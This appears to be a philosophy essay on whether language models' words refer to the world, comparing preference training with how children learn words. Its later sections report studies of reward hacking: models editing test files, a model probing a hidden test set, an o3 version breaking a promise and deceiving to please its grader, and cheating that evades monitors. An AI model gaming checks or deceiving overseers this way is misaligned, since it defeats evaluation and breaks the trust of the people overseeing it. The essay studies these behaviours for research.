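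In the example of the two answers about archers, suppose that the claims one rater can't check are the same ones the others can't check. When three raters vote on such a claim, the true answer wins only 22 percent of the time, compared with 30 percent for a single rater. The share of claims that raters must be able to check then rises from 29 to 36 percent, and it approaches one half as more raters join. More raters help more reliably if they know different things. Agreement among raters is good evidence of truth only if they had some way to find it out. Coyne says that agreement suggests raters are converging on a real standard, but they may also converge on which answer sounds better.

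In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) measured how well people can check facts with internet access. They asked people from an online pool, chosen for general competence rather than skill at fact-checking, to judge whether each of 1,918 sentences from Gemini models' answers was accurate. They also built an AI rater that broke a sentence into separate claims, searched the web, quoted evidence and gave a verdict. Its confidence depended on how often it reached the same verdict in 50 attempts.

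| Who judged the sentences | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One person | 75.1% |
| A majority of several people | 80.6% |
| The AI rater | 87.7% |
| The AI rater, with people deciding its least confident cases | 89.3% |
| The same, with people also seeing the evidence it had found | 91.3% |

The AI rater was better overall, but people scored 71 percent to its 60 percent on the 280 sentences it was least confident about. This is why dividing the work between them produced the best results.

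Jain and colleagues also tested different kinds of help with the difficult sentences. Showing people only the AI rater's search results and the evidence it had selected raised their accuracy when the rater's verdict was right and did not lower it when the verdict was wrong. Adding the rater's reasoning and verdict helped more when the verdict was right, but also led people to repeat the rater's mistakes. Showing them two opposing arguments, one for each verdict, made no clear difference.

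In a later round, the raters had more practice and scored 82.7 percent on their own. The evidence no longer helped them, and seeing everything, including the AI rater's verdict and confidence, made them less accurate. They also took about twice as long per sentence as the first-round raters, so extra time may explain part of the improvement. Jain and colleagues conclude that developers will have to keep adapting their help to the skill of the people using it.

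These results give some support to Coelho Mollo and Millière's view. If a rater's verdict depends on what a search turns up, the facts can influence which answers raters prefer, at least where the sources are reliable. But the raters checked single sentences, which is easier than checking a whole answer, since a whole answer may mislead by leaving something out. Jain and colleagues also took the correct verdicts from other, more careful human raters, so the accuracy figures measure agreement with those raters.

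The results also weaken the assumption that only a human can connect feedback to the world. An AI rater that searches for evidence can have better access to a fact than a person who guesses. A critic such as Cojocariu would say that both the rater and the model then get their connection to the world from the people who wrote the web pages. A human rater who looks up a battle in an encyclopedia relies on its writers in the same way.

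### Meaning where nobody can check

Evaluators do differ in what they can check, and this matters for grounding, at least on Coelho Mollo and Millière's theory. But what they can check varies mainly with the kind of claim, and only to some extent between children and models. This difference can explain why preference training might ground a model's states on one subject and not on another, but not why all of a child's words would be grounded and none of a model's. On subjects where every rater is in the talkative rater's position, the approval-versus-truth objection to preference training is correct.

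Words can keep their meaning even when nobody can check the claim. The girl can say a cow is behind the barn when it is too dark for anyone to look. "Cow" means the same there as it did at the fence, and it would be odd if its meaning changed when somebody fetched a torch. She could also say that a cow stood in this field on the morning of the Battle of Crécy. Nobody will ever know whether that is true, but the sentence is still about a cow because she has put familiar words together in a familiar way.

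People learn what sentences mean in situations where somebody can recognise whether they are true. The philosopher Michael Dummett asked how such training could give anyone an idea of truth that goes beyond what people can recognise. Most philosophers think he expected too much of the training. His challenge applies to children as much as to models, so it can't support an objection aimed only at models.

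Whether a model's answer tracks a fact that raters couldn't check depends partly on what happens inside the model. Ratings from people who checked famous dates, such as those of Hastings and Agincourt, may have given it an internal state whose function is to track the dates of battles, including obscure ones. But ratings of claims that people couldn't check may have strengthened a separate habit of producing plausible numbers. Either could produce the same date for an obscure battle, such as "1346", but only the internal state would have the function of tracking dates. On theories in which a word's history determines what it refers to, the answer would be about the battle either way.

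Words that appear only in claims nobody can check are harder to defend in this way. A chatbot's statements about its own feelings may be the clearest example. When a child says that something hurts, her parents can look for a grazed knee or a clutched jaw, and they know from their own lives what usually goes with pain. A rater who reads that a chatbot found a question fascinating has no such signs. She can rate the remark higher because it is charming or lower because it is presumptuous, but she can't base her rating on whether the chatbot was fascinated.

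## What the learner does when approval and the world disagree

Suppose the girl's father finds it charming that she calls the cow a horse, and claps whenever she does. She might keep saying "horse" because he likes it, or switch to "cow" when she hears the farmer use the word. Her choice would be better evidence of whether her word depends on the animal or on his approval than any number of days on which he clapped for the right name. On those days, the correct word was also the one that pleased him.

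*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about AI systems. It mentions a program that earned a reward for collecting a coin in a video game and learned to run to the right instead. While the coin is at the right-hand end of the level, nobody can tell by watching whether the program is going for the coin or just running right, so an experimenter has to move the coin to find out.

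When approval and the facts disagree, we can see which one a learner follows, but not always why. If the girl keeps saying "horse", she may believe her father, she may be humouring him, or she may not understand that a name he likes could be wrong. Only the last explanation would support the approval-versus-truth objection.

### Infants and toddlers who object

*Social Inference May Guide Early Lexical Learning* describes a 2003 experiment in which the psychologists Koenig and Echols showed 16-month-olds pictures of a chair, a duck, a cat, a ball and a shoe while a person or a loudspeaker named each one. Some infants heard only correct names, and others heard only wrong ones, such as "That's a shoe" for the cat. The infants looked longer at a person who gave wrong names, but not at a loudspeaker that did the same. The names were equally wrong in both cases, so the infants apparently expected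 people in particular to name things correctly. However, a long look could mean surprise, confusion or just interest in somebody odd.

*Origins of verbal logic* (Pea, 1982) found that older children, aged two to three, could correct false statements and affirm true ones without being asked to. Pea concluded that they already knew something about truth conditions, meaning how things must be for a sentence to be true. Davidson thought a child must grasp something close to this to have mastered "cow", namely that a sentence can be false whatever anyone says.

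*Getting to No* (Reuter, Feiman and Snedeker, 2018) describes earlier work in which two-year-olds searched for a hidden toy. Children who heard "It's not in the bucket" correctly looked in the other hiding place, a toy house. But the paper also cites studies in which children as old as four or five did badly at judging whether negative sentences were true. Perhaps the search was easier because the children wanted the toy, while they gained nothing by judging a sentence correctly.

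Children also remember who has been wrong. In *Trust in Testimony* (2004), Koenig, Clément and Harris introduced three- and four-year-olds to one person who named familiar things correctly and another who named them wrongly. Both then offered names for unfamiliar objects. Only children who could consistently say which person had been right or wrong preferred the accurate person's new names. To judge which speaker is accurate, a child has to compare what each one says with the objects, using words she already knows.

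Raters tend to favour a confident answer, and so do preschoolers. Brosseau-Liard, Cassels and Birch (2014), in *You Seem Certain but You Were Wrong Before*, tested 96 four- and five-year-olds, who preferred to believe a confident speaker over a hesitant one. When only the hesitant speaker had been right before, older children favoured accuracy more than younger ones did. According to *Retrospective inferences in selective trust*, children from the age of four also prefer information from people who are older, stronger, more familiar or nicer.

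### Children who take an adult's word for it

Two-year-olds often believe an adult who says that an object resembling one familiar thing is really another. Those with larger vocabularies tend to believe this more readily, so their trust can't be explained simply by not knowing the words.

*The pragmatic role of trust in young children's interpretation of unfamiliar signals* describes a 2010 experiment in which the psychologist Vikram Jaswal and his colleagues found more persistent trust. Three-year-olds had to find a hidden sticker. An adult told some of them it was in a place where it wasn't, and for others she put an arrow on the wrong place. Both groups first searched where she had indicated. The children who saw the arrow soon learned to look elsewhere, but those who heard her speak kept believing her and missing the sticker.

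This might mean that young children trust speech more than other signals. Or the children who saw the arrow might still have trusted the adult and decided they had misunderstood what an arrow was for, which would be harder to conclude about a plain sentence. *Epistemology for Beginners* offers a related explanation, the "Optimist Epistemologist Hypothesis", that young children can recognise an assertion as false but often don't because they are so trusting. Trust is usually sensible, since children can't find out for themselves about germs or the shape of the Earth, as Pasquini et al. (2007) point out.

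The child who keeps searching the wrong place gives some support to the tu quoque reply. Like the child who believes in Santa Claus, she believes something false because an adult told her so, but her belief is about where a sticker is, not about what the adult would like.

St. Pierre, White and colleagues (2025), in *The Quest for Truth*, tested what children do after they have checked a claim. They showed 144 children between five and seven a row of five Russian dolls and asked which was heaviest. Every child pointed to the biggest. The experimenter then falsely said that the smallest was the heaviest and asked again, and 125 children pointed to the smallest.

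The experimenter moved the dolls within reach and left the room for a minute. While she was away, 86 children picked up the smallest doll and at least one other, which was enough to discover that she was wrong. When she came back and asked a third time, about a third of them still told her that the smallest was the heaviest. They did so 43 percent of the time if she had a foreign accent and 29 percent if she had a local one.

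St. Pierre and colleagues suggest that children, like adults, can endorse a claim they don't believe. A few of the children may have lifted the dolls without comparing them properly, but it is hard to believe that all of them did, since the biggest doll weighed ten times as much as the smallest. If a child has just held both dolls and still agrees with the experimenter about which is heaviest, nobody would conclude that the child takes "heaviest" to mean "whatever the experimenter says".

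### Juice

Young children want things as well as praise. If the girl asks for juice and her father, delighted by the new word, says "Clever girl!" but hands her milk, her request has failed despite his approval. It succeeds if he pours the juice, even while grumbling about her manners. To get the juice, she needs him to understand the word, whether or not he approves of what she said.

This gives the child a stake in being understood, which the model in Xu and colleagues' simulation lacked. On Coelho Mollo and Millière's theory, it also gives her word "juice" a world-involving function that doesn't depend on praise. She keeps saying the word partly because it gets her juice, and whether it has worked depends on what is in the cup.

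But the stake applies to only some of her words. A toddler who says "moon" usually only wants somebody to look at it. The children who kept missing the sticker also show that having a stake doesn't guarantee that a learner will follow the facts.

Whether a model has anything comparable depends on what counts as comparable. A model that opens files on a computer will fail if it gets a file's name wrong, even if its request is polite. Cojocariu would object that nothing happens to the model as a result, whereas the girl goes thirsty. Coelho Mollo and Millière require only that the failure affects which behaviors training preserves, which developers can arrange.

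### Rewards without an approver

Verifiable rewards are the usual way to arrange it. *From Base Model to Frontier Reasoner*, a university lecture page, outlines a typical set-up with more than 100,000 problems in subjects such as mathematics, programming and logic. The model attempts each problem 16 to 64 times. A correct attempt scores 1 and an incorrect one scores 0. Training then makes an attempt more or less likely according to its advantage over the others:

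advantage = (r − μ) / σ

Here r is the score of the attempt, μ is the average score on that problem, and σ is the standard deviation, which measures how much the scores vary. If 4 of 16 attempts are correct, μ is 0.25 and σ is 0.43. Each correct attempt then has an advantage of 1.73 and each incorrect one has an advantage of −0.58. If all 16 are correct, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

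A confident tone doesn't change the score on an automatic check, so the approval-versus-truth objection doesn't apply here in its original form. Whether a program runs depends on what a computer does with it. The date of the Battle of Crécy is less clear, because the check compares the model's answer with a key that a person wrote. If that person had entered 1356 instead of 1346, training would reward the wrong date, just as it would with a misinformed rater. The check removes the influence of the rater's taste but still relies on someone's account of the battle.

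Models can also pass a check without doing what it was meant to check for. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, define reward hacking as behaviour that scores highly without solving the task in the intended way, and note that recent frontier models still do it. Højmark and colleagues examined two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to write programs that passed automatic tests. Both learned to edit the test files. In another case they describe, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol submitted intermediate work designed to reveal the contents of a hidden test set.

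Developers can use a second program, called a monitor, to spot cheating and penalise it, but Hu and colleagues warn that this can teach a model to cheat in ways the monitor misses. Their alternative lets the model learn from the cheating the monitor catches, but confines that learning to a separate set of parameters, which the developers delete after training. The method worked in small models with simple monitors.

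An objector can therefore restate the complaint to be about passing checks instead of winning approval. A model that edits the tests gets its reward even though the program still doesn't work. The child could get her juice by crying instead of speaking, but her reward is harder to fake because it is the juice itself.

### When the grader and the developer disagree

A model that has learned to satisfy checks may start to take account of who or what is checking. Højmark and colleagues call this reward-seeking, which they define as the degree to which a model represents its grader (the automatic process that scores its answers) and adjusts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. A model can also earn high rewards without representing its grader.

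Researchers measured reward-seeking by changing what models believed about their graders. They trained the models further on thousands of invented documents, including memos, news articles and academic papers. The documents described what the grader rewarded and what somebody else wanted, but never how a model should respond. The researchers used this method because a capable model that was simply told what its grader liked might not believe it, or might notice the test.

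In one version of the documents, for example, the grader prefers single quotation marks in computer code and users prefer double ones. A second copy of the same model learns the reverse. If the first copy then uses more single quotation marks than the second, the model is siding with the grader. Højmark and colleagues measured the size of the effect as a gap in log-odds:

gap = log( p₁ / (1 − p₁) ) − log( p₂ / (1 − p₂) )

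Here p₁ is how often the first copy uses single quotation marks, and p₂ is how often the second copy does. A positive gap means the model leans towards the grader. They first tried the method on models they had trained to please a particular party, and it mostly identified the right party. The exception was a model trained to please users, which still leaned towards the grader on three of four tests.

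They then applied it to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of a training run for capabilities that included no safety training. The documents set the grader against users, against OpenAI's leadership and against European law, which served as a control. The gap in favour of the grader, averaged over 14 coding tests, grew from the early version to the late one in all three contests. It changed little in contests that didn't involve the grader, such as users against leadership.

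Quotation marks are a matter of taste, so Højmark and colleagues also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would never use a certain editing tool, and then needed the tool to finish its task. These are the rates at which it broke the promise:

| What the documents said | Early version | Late version |
|---|---|---|
| The grader rewards finishing the task; the leadership wants honesty | 40% | 87% |
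| The grader rewards honesty; the leadership wants the task finished | 24% | 9% |

The model's beliefs about the grader changed the odds that it would break its promise by a factor of about 2 in the early version and 68 in the late one. Before it saw any documents, the late version already broke its promise at close to the 87 percent rate. So learning that the leadership demanded honesty made little difference when the grader wanted the task finished, but the model nearly stopped lying when it learned that the grader rewarded honesty. The late version was also much more sensitive than the early one to beliefs about the grader in a second test, where it had to falsify a regulatory report to succeed.

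The evidence comes from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks, and on two of the four main tests the growth over training was small or uncertain. Training on invented documents may also have changed the models in other ways. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after training with verifiable rewards, and did not find the effect. Højmark and colleagues had warned that such a result on a new model could mean either that the model doesn't seek reward or that the documents hadn't worked properly. So reward-seeking can grow during training, but it isn't clear how often.

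### Why pleasing the grader might spread

Researchers have begun to explain such changes with the mathematics of evolution. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the amount by which one batch of training strengthens a behaviour is:

Δθ = κη × π × Ā

Here π is the share of attempts that show the behaviour, Ā is the average advantage of those attempts, and κη is a constant for the training method. A behaviour that appears in 1% of attempts with an average advantage of 1 gains a fifth as much per batch as one that appears in 50% with an average advantage of 0.1. The rare behaviour's gains grow as it becomes more common.

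If aiming for the grader's approval and aiming to do the task well lead to the same answers, they earn the same rewards, so training favours neither. It favours aiming for approval only where that earns more reward, for instance where the grader rewards something the developers didn't intend. Cases where the two aims lead to different answers therefore matter during training as well as in testing afterwards.

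The variety of training tasks may also matter. *Physics of RL* uses a simplified mathematical model to argue that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge, because working out what the grader rewards helps on every task, whereas a trick suited to one kind of task doesn't carry over to others. In this model, reward-seeking can start out extremely rare and still dominate if the tasks are varied enough. In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues present a more general framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, for measuring how different training pressures make a trait more or less common. They propose these measurements as a shared basis for testing the mostly qualitative arguments about why traits spread.

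The argument in *Physics of RL* leaves a gap, because doing what the developers intended would also be useful on every kind of task. The variety of tasks can explain why a general strategy beats a collection of narrow tricks, but the argument also needs faulty graders to explain why that strategy would be to please the grader rather than to do what the developers intended.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology that separates change due to selection from change that occurs as a trait is passed on. The selection part depends on how closely the trait correlates with reward. Three features of a model's internal activity were tracked while it trained on school mathematics problems. A feature's initial correlation with reward was associated with the direction in which selection moved it, though the size of the change varied.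 But a feature can correlate with reward without helping to earn it, like the colour of the small balls in Sober's toy, which sorts balls by size. The equation can therefore predict which features will spread, but not what function they serve.

### Insincerity and reference

A late version of o3 that breaks its promise in order to please a grader looks like a liar, and a liar's words still refer to things in the world. A salesman who tells every customer what she wants to hear about a car is still talking about the car. If a model is insincere in this way, its behaviour doesn't support the claim that its words are only about approval.

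Some of Højmark and colleagues' examples fit this description well. In one, a user asked for an odd number, but the model also had information that the grader would reward even ones, and it disregarded the user's request. It could hardly do this reliably without some way of telling odd numbers from even ones. In another, the model wrote "This is explicit deception" in its reasoning before it broke its promise. Højmark and colleagues picked these examples because they were striking, so they don't show how often models reason like this. But they are what one would expect from a system that tracks what is true separately from what will earn a reward.

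The objector can reply that "insincere" assumes too much. A parrot trained to say "I never touched the biscuits" isn't lying, because it has no belief about the biscuits to hide. Lying seems to require beliefs and intentions, and Ostertag doubts that models have even the intentions that reference requires. A model's written reasoning can't settle the matter, because it is more of the same words the objector doubts.

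Children also learn to use words to refer to things before they learn to say what pleases people. Luchkina and Waxman (2021) conclude from a review of the evidence that verbal reference emerges around a child's first birthday and grows more robust by the second. The children with the Russian dolls were at least five, so a child who said what the experimenter wanted to hear was misusing a word that had referred to weight for years. A model's words could have a similar history if pre-training had already grounded them, or if they inherited their reference from other speakers. If neither is true, the words had no earlier meaning for the model to misuse, even if we call it a liar.

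A better test would change what earns approval and see whether the learner goes back to the facts. St. Pierre and colleagues included something like this in their experiment. A second adult, who hadn't made the false claim, offered each child a prize for putting the heaviest doll on a scale. If a child had agreed that the smallest doll was the heaviest but then put the biggest on the scale, she would have shown that she knew the difference all along. The researchers left the results out of their main analysis because the second adult also always had a different accent from the first.

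Changing what the grader rewards has a similar effect on a model. The late version of o3 mostly kept its promise once it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, so training hadn't removed its ability to do what it had said it would. A system that could produce only pleasing phrases, with no record of which tool it had promised not to use, would have difficulty doing this. However, the tool and the promise both appeared in the text of the task, so the result doesn't extend to things outside the text, such as cows or medieval battles.

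An experimenter could teach a model that one grader checks the date of the Battle of Crécy against chronicles and another prefers the answer 1356. If the model then gives 1346 to the first and 1356 to the second, the objector could say that it has learned only about the graders. But it would be much harder to maintain that the model is only tracking approval if it also gave the right dates for battles neither grader had marked, and used 1346 to work out Edward III's age at Crécy.
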